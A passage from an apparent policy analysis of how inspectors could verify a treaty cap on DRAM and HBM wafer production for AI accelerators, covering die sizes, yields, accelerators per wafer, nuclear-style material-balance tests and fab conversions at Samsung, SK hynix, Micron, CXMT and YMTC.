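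The government seems to have been more flexible about upgrades since then. In October 2026, Samsung and SK hynix were modernising their Chinese fabs to make more advanced memory, according to Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Samsung said it was working closely with Washington. Expansion is harder, and in November officials were holding up American equipment that SK hynix wanted for its flash fab in Dalian, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The company had argued that more production in Dalian would help pay for the memory plants it plans in New York.

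A treaty could adopt the yearly plan with little change. Each fab would list the machines it expected to receive, and inspectors would compare the list with suppliers' deliveries and the register. But the American system relies on officials' judgement about what to allow, and negotiations over a factory in New York can affect their decisions. Other governments would want fixed rules and an international body to apply them. The licences also cover only equipment subject to American law, so a fab could buy Chinese machines without a licence.

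Breakdowns have been a difficulty from the start, because companies can't predict months ahead which machines will fail. American officials promised to process urgent requests quickly, but many people in the industry doubted they would. A treaty could let a fab immediately replace a broken tool with one of the same rated speed, provided that inspectors sealed the old one or saw it leave. It would also need to limit spare parts, because a company that ordered enough of them might be able to rebuild the tool it had declared broken.

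## Converting wafers into memory and AI accelerators

The wafer balance and the tool count both give inspectors a number of wafers. To judge how much a missing 1,000 wafers would matter, they need to know how many accelerators those wafers could supply with memory:

*accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × wafer yield × stacking yield ÷ dies per accelerator*

Wafer yield is the share of dies that pass the tests on the wafer, and stacking yield is the share of finished HBM stacks that work. Other types of DRAM have a packaging yield instead, which is usually high enough to ignore in a rough estimate. The last term includes only memory dies, since the processor comes from a different kind of fab.

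The formula leaves out accelerators that fail when a packaging plant joins the memory to the processor. AI Frontiers estimated that Chinese companies would make about 7 million units of HBM in 2026, enough for some 600,000 working accelerators with eight stacks each, assuming that 70 percent of the packaged accelerators work. (It calls the units dies, but the arithmetic only works if they are stacks.) A 30 percent loss would raise the memory needed per working accelerator by 43 percent. The best packaging plants presumably lose far fewer, so the calculations below ignore this step and slightly overstate the number of accelerators.

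### Dies per wafer

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,686 mm², but dies are rectangular and the ones that hang over the edge are useless. A common approximation subtracts them:

*dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)*

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* is the area of one die. For a 100 mm² die, the formula gives 707 − 67, or 640 dies. Real wafers hold a few percent fewer because the saw needs narrow lanes between the dies.

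Die area is the easiest of the inputs to check, since inspectors can measure it on shop-bought chips. *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook* (Choe, 2025) lists measurements by the analysis firm TechInsights. On the 1b generation, the 16-gigabit (2 GB) dies of Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are all between 36.7 and 38.0 mm². CXMT's 16-gigabit DDR5 die, on its G4 node, is 66.99 mm². According to ahanova.pages.dev, a Chinese researcher who took a module apart on video measured the CXMT die at 68.06 mm², which is less than 2 percent larger.

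CXMT's die is about as large as Micron's first 16-gigabit DDR5 die, which TechInsights' *Industry-leading DDR5 Technology* lists at 66.26 mm². SK hynix's first was larger, at 75.21 mm². SK hynix has since roughly doubled the number of 16-gigabit DDR5 dies on a wafer, from about 860 to 1,750, by moving to its 1b process.

No similarly careful measurement of an HBM4 die seems to be public, but Micron gave some relevant figures at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. According to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Micron said that a typical accelerator with eight 12-high HBM4 stacks contains over 12,000 mm² of silicon, and that the memory could have more than eight times the area of the processor.

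It is not clear what the 12,000 mm² includes. If it covers only the 96 DRAM dies, each has an area of 125 mm², which gives about 510 dies per wafer. If it also covers the eight base dies, the average is 115 mm², which gives 550. If it includes the processor as well, the average is about 103 mm², which gives about 620.

The only published die size for the next generation, HBM4E, is 145 to 150 mm² for a 32-gigabit die. It comes from backlist's *HBM4E die size points to a memory supply bottleneck through 2030*, a one-line summary on a link-sharing site, so it is weaker evidence.

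| Die | Capacity (Gbit) | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Memory per wafer before losses (TB) | Source of the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung 1b LPDDR5X | 16 | 36.68 | 1,817 | 3.6 | Choe |
| SK hynix 1b DDR5 | 16 | 37.98 | 1,753 | 3.5 | Choe |
| Micron 1-beta LPDDR5 | 16 | 36.78 | 1,812 | 3.6 | Choe |
| CXMT G4 DDR5 | 16 | 66.99 | 974 | 1.9 | Choe |
| Micron HBM4 | 24 | 103–125 | 510–620 | 1.5–1.9 | Calculated from ServeTheHome |
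| HBM4E | 32 | 145–150 | 417–432 | 1.7 | backlist |

### Yields

Stacking multiplies losses because a single failure can ruin the whole stack. If each die in a 12-high stack bonds properly 98 percent of the time, the chance that all 12 do is 0.98¹², or 78 percent. The chance is 85 percent with eight dies and 72 percent with 16. The good dies in a failed stack are usually lost too, so manufacturers test dies before stacking them. If they stacked untested dies from wafers with an 80 percent yield, only about 7 percent of 12-high stacks would contain only good dies.

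According to TrendForce, the vertical connections also become a bottleneck at 12 or 16 layers. Wang and colleagues think this is partly why Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra accelerator will probably use 12-high rather than 16-high HBM4E, since taller stacks waste more wafers while memory is scarce.

Most published yields come from Korean newspapers quoting unnamed people in the industry, and yields can change a lot within a year. TrendForce's *Samsung’s 1c DRAM Yields Reportedly Reach up to 70%* (2025) put the wafer yield of Samsung's 1c node at 50 to 70 percent in tests, up from less than 30 percent in 2024. Chen, in *Samsung enlarges 1c DRAM die size, yields stuck at 60%*, reposted a report that Samsung had enlarged the die to make it more stable, which left fewer chips per wafer. 권 (2026), in *메모리 반도체 3사, 'HBM4 수율' 경쟁 점화…하반기 수익 판가름*, wrote in July that the 1c yield had passed 80 percent early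 in the year. According to TrendForce, the industry generally regards a yield of about 80 percent as mature.

Reports on HBM4 yields disagree more. In the same July article, 권 mentioned an estimate of about 70 percent for Samsung. In August, *Samsung’s HBM4 Yield Reportedly Hits 80% as HBM Race Heats Up* (TrendForce, 2026) gave Samsung a reported 80 percent, up from below 60 percent in February, and cited an estimate for SK hynix in the 80s. But on 6 November, *SK하이닉스 HBM4 수율 60%대 향상…삼성 추격에 생산 효율 높인다* (조, 2026) reported that SK hynix had raised its yield to the mid-60s. Six days later, *消息称 SK 海力士 HBM4 良率已突破 70%* (杨, 2026) cited a Korean report that put SK hynix above 70 percent.

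Reported yields for SK hynix probably differ because some reports describe only the stacking step and others the whole process, not because its yield collapsed in the autumn and recovered within a week. In October the company told investors that its yield across the whole process, including stacking, was among the best in the industry, but it gave no number that would settle the question, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "커스텀 HBM 중요해져…주요 고객과 프로젝트 진행"*.

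The Samsung figures are ambiguous in the same way. If about 80 percent of its 1c dies work and the whole HBM4 process also yields 80 percent, Samsung loses almost nothing in stacking. That is hard to believe, because TrendForce notes that yields can drop at this step even when the dies themselves improve. If the 80 percent applies only to stacking, the combined yield is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, and the July estimate of 70 percent gives 56 percent. For a leading manufacturer, 60 percent is therefore a reasonable central estimate of combined yield, with a plausible range of 50 to 70 percent.

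Some reports use yet another measure. Lillian Chen (2026), in *Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%, sharpening AI memory race*, describes a "reliability yield" above 70 percent in internal tests of Samsung's HBM4E. An inspector would need to know what Samsung tested, and how many dies it had discarded before the tests, to use this number in the formula.

CXMT's HBM yields are much lower. Wang and colleagues assume a wafer yield of 35 percent and a stacking yield of 70 percent for its 8-high HBM3, which gives a combined yield of about 25 percent. These figures are inputs to a market model, and outsiders can't check them. For ordinary DRAM on a node like CXMT's G4, they consider a yield of 85 to 90 percent mature. They suspect that CXMT is still below that range, because its profit margins were low in 2024 and 2025.

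### Why HBM uses about three times as many wafers

Manish Bhatia, Micron's head of operations, said in May 2026 that HBM takes more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM, and that the ratio rises with each generation (Otto 2026, *Micron*). At Hot Chips, Micron gave a ratio of about three for HBM3E compared with DDR5, according to ServeTheHome. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT gets more than three times as many bits from a wafer of conventional DRAM as from a wafer of HBM.

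Micron benefits if buyers believe that HBM is expensive to make, but the die sizes give about the same ratio. Micron makes HBM4 on its 1-beta node, so its LPDDR5 die on that node is a fair comparison. Before losses, a wafer holds 1,812 LPDDR5 dies with 3,624 GB of memory, or 550 HBM4 dies with 1,650 GB, a ratio of 2.2. If 85 percent of the LPDDR5 dies work and 60 percent of the HBM4 dies end up in working stacks, the usable memory is 3,080 GB and 990 GB, and the ratio rises to 3.1.

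So most of the difference comes from the size of the die, and lower yields account for the rest. HBM4 also needs more circuitry than HBM3E, because it has twice as many data lines and each die has 256 separately addressable banks of cells instead of 128. TrendForce's *South Korea Announces US$950 Billion AI Semiconductor Cooperation* (2026) gives a similar explanation for HBM in general, listing larger dies, taller stacks and more complicated packaging.

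The ratio varies with yield and product generation, so negotiators couldn't write it into a treaty as a constant. With a combined HBM yield of 70 percent, it would fall to 2.7. With HBM4E, it would rise if the die size figure is right. A wafer of HBM4E would then hold about as much memory as a wafer of HBM4, even though Micron will make HBM4E on a newer node, while ordinary DRAM gets most of the benefit of that node.

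### How many accelerators one wafer can supply

Nvidia's Rubin accelerator carries 288 GB of HBM4, according to Wccftech's *Samsung Unveils HBM4E Memory*. Micron (2026) supplies 36 GB stacks, each containing 12 DRAM dies, for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. Eight of these stacks provide 288 GB and contain 96 dies.

A wafer with 550 dies and a combined yield of 60 percent gives 330 usable dies, enough for 3.4 accelerators. A country that wanted 100,000 accelerators a year would need about 29,000 wafers a year, or 2,400 a month. That is 0.11 percent of the roughly 2.2 million wafers that the world's DRAM fabs can start each month.

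The last column of the table shows how many accelerators could be built each year with 1 percent of the world's wafers, or 22,000 wafers a month.

| Combined yield | Accelerators per wafer | Wafers a month for 100,000 accelerators a year | Accelerators a year from 1 percent of world wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.9 | 2,910 | 756,000 |
| 60 percent | 3.4 | 2,420 | 908,000 |
| 70 percent | 4.0 | 2,080 | 1,059,000 |

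Uncertainty about the die area has a similar effect. At a yield of 60 percent, a wafer supplies enough memory for 3.2 accelerators if the die is 125 mm² and 3.9 if it is 103 mm².

The number of dies per accelerator can also change. In October 2026, SK hynix told investors that some customers were cutting stacks from 12 layers to eight to build more accelerators from a limited supply of HBM (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). If each accelerator used 64 HBM4 dies, the wafer in the example would supply 5.2 accelerators instead of 3.4, though each would have 192 GB rather than 288 GB. The usable memory per wafer stays at 990 GB either way, so it is often a better guide than the number of accelerators.

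The base die of each stack is a smaller complication. SemiAnalysis explains that Samsung makes its HBM4 base die on a process for logic chips, so this die doesn't use up DRAM wafers. A manufacturer that made the base die in its DRAM fab would need 104 dies in total per accelerator, and a wafer would supply 3.2 accelerators.

#### Accelerators with LPDDR or GDDR

An accelerator without HBM can need far fewer wafers. For LPDDR, the next table assumes 2 GB dies the size of Micron's and an 85 percent yield. For GDDR7, SK hynix has presented a 3 GB chip, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix to tease 48Gbps/24Gb GDDR7, 14.4Gbps LPDDR6 and Samsung 36GB HBM4*, but its die size does not seem to be public. The table therefore uses a hypothetical GDDR7 card with 96 GB of memory, 70 mm² dies and the same yield.

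| Accelerator | Memory | Dies | Accelerators per wafer | Wafers a month for 100,000 a year | Accelerators a year from 1 percent of world wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB HBM4 | 96 | 3.4 | 2,420 | 0.9 million |
| Qualcomm AI200 | 768 GB LPDDR | 384 | 4.0 | 2,080 | 1.1 million |
| Intel Crescent Island | 160 GB LPDDR5X | 80 | 19 | 430 | 5.1 million |
| Invented card | 96 GB GDDR7 | 32 | 25 | 340 | 6.5 million |

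These accelerators are not equally useful. A wafer of HBM4 supplies 3.4 Rubins, each with a bandwidth of up to 22 TB/s, for a total of about 76 TB/s. The same wafer made into LPDDR supplies 19 Crescent Islands, with a total of about 29 TB/s. The LPDDR wafer provides three times the memory but less than half the bandwidth. LPDDR may be the better use of a wafer for a developer who needs to hold a large sparse model in memory but serve only a few users.

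#### CXMT's wafers

A CXMT wafer currently yields much less memory for AI accelerators than a Micron wafer. If HBM3 takes twice as much area per bit as DDR5 on CXMT's G4 node, which is roughly the ratio at Micron, a 16-gigabit HBM3 die would measure 134 mm² and a wafer would hold about 470 of them. At the 25 percent combined yield, about 115 of those dies would end up in working stacks. They would hold 230 GB, less than a quarter of what a Micron wafer yields, and fill 14 8-high stacks, enough for 1.8 accelerators with eight stacks each.

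Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026. If the increase is steady, CXMT will start about 210,000 HBM wafers in 2026 and get 3 million working stacks from them. AI Frontiers' estimate of 7 million stacks is more than twice as high. It covers all Chinese manufacturers, and AI Frontiers called it highly uncertain, but a better yield alone could explain the gap. At a combined yield of 60 percent, CXMT would get about 7.4 million stacks from the same 210,000 wafers.

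### Uncertain yields and hidden wafers

An error in the estimated yield, unlike an error in the wafer count, would not change inspectors' finding that a country had kept to its wafer limit. Suppose a country keeps to its limit by starting 10,000 HBM wafers a month, and inspectors count them correctly. At a yield of 60 percent, those wafers would supply 412,000 Rubin-type accelerators a year. At 50 percent they would supply 344,000, and at 70 percent 481,000. The limit may therefore allow more or fewer accelerators than negotiators intended, but they can revise it once they know more about yields.

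If inspectors overlook 1,000 wafers a month, the country gets memory for another 41,000 accelerators a year. Knowing the exact yield would not help inspectors find the hidden wafers. It only affects how much usable memory those wafers produce, which is 40 percent more at a 70 percent yield than at 50 percent.

Uncertain yields would be more dangerous if inspectors counted finished stacks and relied on declared yields to check the total. The country could declare a 50 percent yield, achieve 70 percent and report the difference as scrap, which would leave it with enough memory for 137,000 undeclared accelerators a year.

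How much a counting error matters also depends on where it occurs. The table shows how many Rubin-type accelerators a 1 percent error could hide if all the missing wafers became HBM4.

| What inspectors count | Wafer starts a month | Hidden wafers a year | Accelerators a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small fab | 15,000 | 1,800 | 6,200 |
| A large fab | 100,000 | 12,000 | 41,000 |
| CXMT | 350,000 | 42,000 | 144,000 |
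| The world | 2,200,000 | 264,000 | 908,000 |

The table's figures for CXMT assume technology as good as Micron's. At CXMT's present HBM yields and die sizes, 42,000 wafers would provide enough memory for about 76,000 accelerators with 128 GB each. Most small DRAM makers could not produce HBM without buying new equipment or sending their wafers to a company that has it.

The world figure is also a little misleading, because a cheating government can exploit only the errors in its own country's count, and honest mistakes at different fabs partly cancel. The treaty should therefore set accuracy targets for each country, preferably as a number of wafers rather than a percentage. A 1 percent target would let CXMT hide 23 times as many wafers as the small fab.

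The two published forecasts for Samsung differ by about 70,000 wafers a month, enough to make the memory for 2.9 million accelerators a year.

### How nuclear inspectors test for missing material

Nuclear inspectors have a standard test for deciding whether a discrepancy is large enough to worry about. They begin with a balance for each plant and call whatever is left over "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

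*MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Inspectors combine the plant's measurement errors into a standard deviation, σ, which is how far an honest plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) typically strays from zero. They then choose an alarm level. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a level of 1.65σ will produce a false alarm in 5 percent of an honest plant's balances.

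If someone diverts exactly 1.65σ of material, measurement errors will push the MUF below the alarm level half the time. The missing amount has to be another 1.65σ larger to have a 95 percent chance of setting off the alarm, so the smallest diversion that inspectors can reliably detect is about 3.3σ.

For plutonium, the IAEA compares the smallest detectable loss with a "significant quantity" of 8 kg, roughly the amount a country would need for a first bomb. A small plant that handles 100 kg a year with a σ of 1 percent can detect a loss of 3.3 kg, so it passes easily. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which contains about 8 tonnes of plutonium. If σ is again 1 percent, it equals 80 kg, and the smallest detectable loss is 264 kg, enough for 33 bombs. Large plants fail the test because measurement errors grow with throughput but the amount needed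 for a bomb does not.

Japan had a milder version of this problem. In 2003 it reported that its older plant at Tokai had separated 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than expected from its records, about 3 percent of the total. Officials later reduced the gap to 59 kg, which was still more than seven significant quantities. There is no evidence that anyone stole the plutonium. At large plants, inspectors also use cameras, seals and instruments that follow the material during processing, so they don't rely on the annual balance alone.

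#### The same test for wafers

The hypothetical fab in the earlier wafer balance received 345,000 blank wafers in a quarter and could not account for 4,000 of them. Whether this should set off an alarm depends on σ.

| σ as a share of blanks received | σ (wafers) | Alarm level (wafers) | Smallest detectable diversion (wafers) | Accelerators a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 35 | 57 | 114 | 390 |
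| 0.1 percent | 345 | 570 | 1,140 | 3,900 |
| 1 percent | 3,450 | 5,700 | 11,400 | 39,000 |

A shortfall of 4,000 wafers is far above the alarm level if σ is 0.1 percent, but if σ is 1 percent, inspectors would have to accept it as ordinary error, even though the missing wafers could supply memory for nearly 14,000 accelerators.

Negotiators would also need an equivalent of the significant quantity. The 1,280 GB threshold for a monitored cluster in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would be far too small for this purpose, because 1.3 HBM4 wafers, or less than half an LPDDR wafer, hold that much usable memory. A balance could detect only much larger diversions.

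Suppose negotiators want to reliably detect the diversion of enough wafers for 100,000 Rubin-type accelerators a year, or about 7,300 wafers a quarter. Then σ can't be larger than 2,200 wafers. That is 0.7 percent of quarterly starts at a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month, 0.2 percent of starts in a country with CXMT's capacity, and 0.03 percent of starts worldwide. The same number of Crescent Islands would take 1,300 wafers a quarter, so σ could be no larger than about 390 wafers, or 0.13 percent of starts at the large fab.

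#### Where wafer errors come from

Counting errors should matter little. If a sensor independently misses one wafer in a thousand at random, it will overlook about 345 of the fab's 345,000 wafers. Inspectors who know the error rate can correct for it, leaving a σ of about 19 wafers. A fab four times as large would have a σ only twice as large.

Errors in classifying wafers are a bigger problem. The hypothetical fab reported using 30,000 test wafers. If inspectors can check this figure only by comparing it with similar fabs, they might be uncertain by 10 percent, or 3,000 wafers. The smallest diversion they could reliably detect would then be 9,900 wafers a quarter, or enough memory for 136,000 accelerators a year. That exceeds the 100,000 they were looking for, even if every sensor works perfectly. The uncertainty grows in proportion to the fab's size, as it does at a plutonium plant, because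 a fab with more production lines needs more test wafers.

Combining several quarters makes diversion easier to detect when the errors are random. Suppose σ is 500 wafers a quarter and a fab diverts 1,000 each quarter. A single balance has a 64 percent chance of setting off the alarm. Over four quarters, the missing wafers add up to 4,000 while σ only doubles to 1,000, so the chance rises to 99 percent. But if the error is the same every quarter, as it would be if a fab always overstated its number of test wafers by a believable amount, σ grows as fast as the diversion and a longer record doesn't improve detection.

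More frequent balances also mean more false alarms. With 40 fabs and quarterly balances, a 5 percent false alarm rate would produce about eight a year, and inspectors would have to investigate each one at a company that had done nothing wrong. They could raise the alarm threshold to 3σ, which would reduce false alarms to roughly one in 740 balances, but the smallest diversion they could detect with 95 percent confidence would then rise from 3.3σ to about 4.65σ.

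The better remedy is to count test wafers instead of estimating how many there are. Inspectors could require the fab to number each test wafer before use and keep the used wafers until inspectors had examined a random sample. They would easily recognise a wafer covered in finished memory dies. Reclaim companies polish the number off, so the fab would have to record it before sending a wafer out and give the wafer a new number when it came back.

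## Following fabs that change what they make

In 2026, some memory makers moved wafers from one type of DRAM to another inside the same fabs, which leaves the total DRAM wafer count unchanged. Others began converting flash or processor plants to DRAM, which adds to the total. A register of DRAM fabs would not list some of these plants.

### Switching between types of DRAM

A fab that makes DDR5 can switch to HBM, LPDDR or GDDR on the same node by loading a different mask set and adjusting some of its tools. A company that already sells both types of chip has both mask sets on hand, but a new design takes a year or more. Chipmakers rarely publish exact production times, so the times in the table are rough estimates.

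| Step | DDR5 to LPDDR or GDDR | DDR5 to HBM | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | Load another set | Load another set | Hours, if the masks exist |
| Wafer processing | Same tools | Same tools | About three months |
| Vertical connections | None | Etch holes and fill them with copper | A few weeks |
| Packaging | Ordinary packaging line | Grind wafers thin, stack and bond dies | Two to six weeks |
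| Testing | Wafers and finished chips | Wafers, dies and finished stacks | Days to weeks |

An LPDDR chip therefore takes roughly four months from blank wafer to finished product, and an HBM stack takes five or six.

A wafer's memory type is fixed once the fab has patterned the first layer, because each chip design has its own layout from that layer up. A fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month has about 300,000 on the line, and it can't turn the DDR5 wafers among them into HBM. If its government ordered it to make only HBM from 1 January, DDR5 wafers would keep coming out until the end of March, and the first HBM stacks would be ready around June.

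A switch to HBM also temporarily affects the wafer balance. Suppose HBM wafers stay at the site for an extra month while the fab makes the vertical connections. If the fab moves 10,000 wafers a month to HBM, the number in process rises from 300,000 to 310,000, and the fab finishes 10,000 fewer wafers than usual during the changeover. Inspectors who assumed the line always held 300,000 wafers would think 10,000 had disappeared.

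#### Stacking lines and base dies

A fab can change masks in an afternoon, but the company also needs enough packaging capacity to stack the HBM dies. The newsletter writer markinstitute argues in *The Memory Misread* that packaging limits HBM output, and that any wafers the packaging lines can't absorb become ordinary DRAM. The fab can make that switch only for wafers it hasn't started. Wafers that already carry HBM patterns would have to wait in storage.

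New stacking lines take years to build. Samsung planned to break ground on an HBM expansion at Onyang in October 2026 and start production there in 2029 (Wang 2026, *Samsung to break ground on Onyang HBM expansion in October*). SK hynix expects to complete a 19 trillion won (about $12 billion) packaging plant in Cheongju at the end of 2027 and open another in Indiana in the second half of 2028. CXMT is expanding its HBM lines in Shanghai (KrASIA, *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch*).

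HBM4 also uses wafers from outside the DRAM fab. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung allocates more than half of 4nm foundry capacity to HBM4* that base dies took up 50 to 60 percent of Samsung's 4 nm logic capacity by August 2026. A government planning a sudden switch to HBM4 would have to reserve that capacity or stockpile base dies beforehand.

Stacking capacity and base dies don't limit a switch to LPDDR or GDDR, which go through ordinary packaging plants. A fab that already makes LPDDR for phones can sell the chips to an accelerator company instead without changing its production.

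### The shifts of 2026

In March, *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply* (Garg, 2026) described memory makers moving capacity from conventional DRAM to HBM. A month later, TrendForce relayed a Korean report that SK hynix would ship 20 to 30 percent less HBM4 than planned because Nvidia's Rubin was late. SK hynix expected orders for HBM3E and server DRAM to make up the difference.

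By June, SK hynix was reportedly delaying the conversion of some HBM3E lines to HBM4, according to a Chosun Biz report cited in Overclock3D's *SK Hynix to prioritise DDR5 expansion over HBM4 in new production push*. According to Wccftech's *After Earning Major Profits From HBM*, ordinary DRAM was so scarce that SK hynix expected to earn more from it in the short term, and the company could already meet the demand for Rubin. *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, 2026) mentions Korean reports that SK hynix was also shifting more capacity to ordinary DRAM.

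Samsung was reportedly doing something similar in July. According to *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels* (Wang, 2026), both companies were giving additional or flexible capacity to server DDR5 and other conventional memory, but kept the HBM volumes they had promised customers.

These reports come mostly from unnamed people in the industry, and a delay in moving from HBM3E to HBM4 is not itself a move away from HBM. Still, they suggest that companies adjust their product mix within months when prices change. Long contracts may slow these changes. 董 reports that SK hynix told investors in October that five-year agreements with 14 customers covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. A government in a hurry could override such contracts.

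#### HBM's share of DRAM capacity

The Bell, cited by TrendForce in October 2025, reported that about 30 percent of SK hynix's DRAM capacity went to HBM in 2025 and forecast that HBM would make up nearly 40 percent of the company's DRAM output by 2027. It also expected capacity to reach 620,000 wafers a month in late 2026. If capacity is at least that high in 2027, 40 percent would be about 248,000 wafers a month or more. The forecast predates the summer's shift towards DDR5, so the company may reach that share later.

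*三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%* (卜, 2026) cites an industry estimate that Samsung will also increase its HBM production, from about 180,000 wafers a month in 2026 to about 250,000 in 2027. It also reports that Samsung executive Kim Taewoo expects HBM's share of the whole industry's DRAM wafer capacity to rise from about 20 percent to nearly 30 percent.

Using the earlier capacity estimates, HBM production would rise from 440,000 wafers a month (20 percent of 2.2 million) to 741,000 at the end of 2027 (30 percent of the expected 2.47 million). That increase would take up all the growth in DRAM capacity during the year, leaving slightly fewer wafers for all other types combined than there are now. Phone and PC makers would therefore face tighter supply even though total wafer starts had risen by 12 percent.

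### An unchanged count

Suppose a fab starts 100,000 wafers a month and makes only LPDDR for phones. It then moves 10,000 of those monthly wafers to accelerator memory, either by making HBM4 or by selling LPDDR to an accelerator company. The table uses the same die sizes and yields as the earlier calculations for Rubin and the Qualcomm AI200.

| | All for phones | 10,000 wafers become HBM4 | 10,000 wafers of LPDDR go to accelerators |
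|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts a month | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wafers for phones | 100,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Usable memory a month (TB) | 308,000 | 287,000 | 308,000 |
| Accelerators supplied a year | 0 | 412,000 Rubins | 481,000 AI200s |

The wafer count still works after such switches, so inspectors don't have to revise the register each time DDR5 becomes more profitable than HBM. But they could report full compliance in all three cases, even though in two of them the fab has begun supplying memory for more than 400,000 accelerators a year.

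Total memory output gives a weak clue. It falls by 7 percent if the fab switches to HBM4, because a wafer of HBM holds about a third as much usable memory. A drop in yield would look much the same from outside, and output doesn't change if the fab sells its LPDDR to a different customer.

### Plants that start or stop making DRAM

Flash plants are the most obvious candidates for conversion to DRAM. SK hynix describes the NAND flash process as "substantially similar" to the DRAM process, except that flash has no capacitors. But DRAM needs more lithography and less etching than flash, so an owner would have to replace some of the equipment, and the same hall would probably process fewer DRAM wafers than flash wafers.

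Converting a fab can be much faster than building one because the building already exists. SK hynix expects to open its first cleanroom at Yongin in the first quarter of 2027, after about two years of construction. At M15X, it started the first wafers less than six months after opening the cleanroom in October 2025. A company that already had a suitable cleanroom and a stock of tools might therefore need only months for a conversion, and satellite images would show little of the work.

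#### Samsung's Hwaseong Line 12

Line 12 at Samsung's Hwaseong campus used to make about 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month of an older kind of flash with a single layer of cells. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Ends Last 2D NAND Line as Early as March* (2026) cites a Korean report that Samsung planned to convert the line to make 1c DRAM and had told customers about the closure the year before. The shutdown began in March, according to TweakTown's *MLC NAND prices have tripled*. Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung boosts Hwaseong DRAM capacity as it converts older NAND lines* that by the end of July Samsung had finished closing an older flash fab at Hwaseong and moving its equipment, and that general-purpose DRAM capacity was on course to rise about 15 percent by the end of the year.

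Samsung's Line 12 is becoming an "end fab". According to DIGITIMES (2026), it will add the metal wiring and carry out the last steps on wafers from other buildings, which should ease a bottleneck in 1c production. A counter for blank wafers at its door would presumably read zero, and it would be a mistake to add 80,000 to 100,000 wafers to Samsung's DRAM capacity.

Line 12 could still raise the output of the whole campus. Suppose a DRAM fab can build transistors and capacitors on 120,000 wafers a month but can wire only 100,000, which limits its capacity to 100,000. If a neighbouring end fab takes over some of the wiring, capacity rises to 120,000, although neither building has gained an entrance for blank wafers. Inspectors would have to recalculate the capacity of the connected site, as they would for buildings with a wafer bridge.

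Many Samsung buildings are hard to classify. DIGITIMES reports that in November 2025 the P1 fab at Pyeongtaek and the Hwaseong campus both made flash as well as DRAM. Samsung designed P4 at Pyeongtaek for DRAM, flash and processors, then reportedly decided to use it only for DRAM. P5, due for completion in the first half of 2027, will be able to make HBM, other DRAM, flash and possibly processors, according to a news report reproduced by SemiWiki (2026).

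#### YMTC's third fab

YMTC, the Chinese flash maker, plans to start its third fab in Wuhan in late 2026. Sources told Reuters that the fab should reach 50,000 wafers a month in 2027 and eventually 100,000. Tom's Hardware's *China's premiere memory-maker YMTC plans two additional Wuhan fabs* puts the company's two existing fabs at a combined 200,000 wafers a month. It also reports plans for two more fabs the same size as the third, with no firm dates or locations yet.

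The evidence that YMTC will make DRAM there is weaker. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026), an AI-assisted blog post based on other outlets' reports, reports that about half of the new plant's capacity is planned for DRAM. It also mentions LPDDR samples and work on HBM. According to the post, YMTC is unlikely to produce large volumes of DRAM in 2026.

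If the half share is right, the fab would start 50,000 DRAM wafers a month at full capacity, about 2 percent of the world's present capacity. At the HBM yields and die sizes estimated for CXMT, those wafers could supply enough HBM for about 1.1 million accelerators a year, with 128 GB each. YMTC would probably do worse at first because it has never made DRAM in volume. Even a tenth as many accelerators would matter to a treaty, and an inspector working from a list of DRAM makers might never have visited YMTC.

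#### Micron's plant at Tongluo

Micron bought Powerchip's P5 site at Tongluo, Taiwan, in a $1.8 billion deal agreed in January 2026. Powerchip, which makes chips to other companies' designs as well as some older DRAM, would move its own operations out over time. Micron (2026) predicted meaningful DRAM wafer output from the site starting in the second half of 2027.

Micron completed the purchase on 15 March (Micron, 2026). The site has about 300,000 square feet (28,000 m²) of cleanroom, which Micron is refitting for advanced DRAM, including HBM. Micron also planned to start building a second hall there, of about 270,000 square feet, before its financial year ended in early September. It did not give the site's capacity in wafers, and floor area is too crude a measure to estimate it from.

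Micron announced each step because it wanted investors and customers to know. Any sensible treaty would also have registered Micron as a DRAM maker, so inspectors could at least have questioned it. If a government bought a processor plant through an unknown company, inspectors would have neither public announcements nor a registered company to question.

#### Plants leaving DRAM

Fabs can also stop making DRAM. In 2025, Micron was turning its A3 (P2) fab in Taiwan into an advanced packaging line, according to a Taiwanese report cited by TrendForce. If such a fab no longer starts wafers, its entry in the register falls to zero, but the company may be able to make more HBM from wafers started elsewhere.

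Inspectors should keep a closed fab on the register until they have sealed its tools or traced them to another site. Otherwise the company could use the closure to free up room under its country's cap, then reinstall the tools in a flash plant that nobody inspects.

### The price of earlier warning

Conversions from flash could become large enough to undermine a DRAM cap. TrendForce cites an older estimate that YMTC's output of nearly 130,000 wafers a month was about 8 percent of the 3D NAND market, which implies a world total of around 1.6 million wafers a month. Converting a tenth of that to DRAM, wafer for wafer, would add 160,000 wafers a month, or 7 percent of the world's DRAM capacity. The real gain would be smaller because DRAM needs more lithography. But the industry is already moving in this direction, as Micron told investors on a 2026 call transcribed by Moomoo.

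A treaty could respond by requiring notice of conversions, by widening the register to other kinds of fab, or both.

#### Notice

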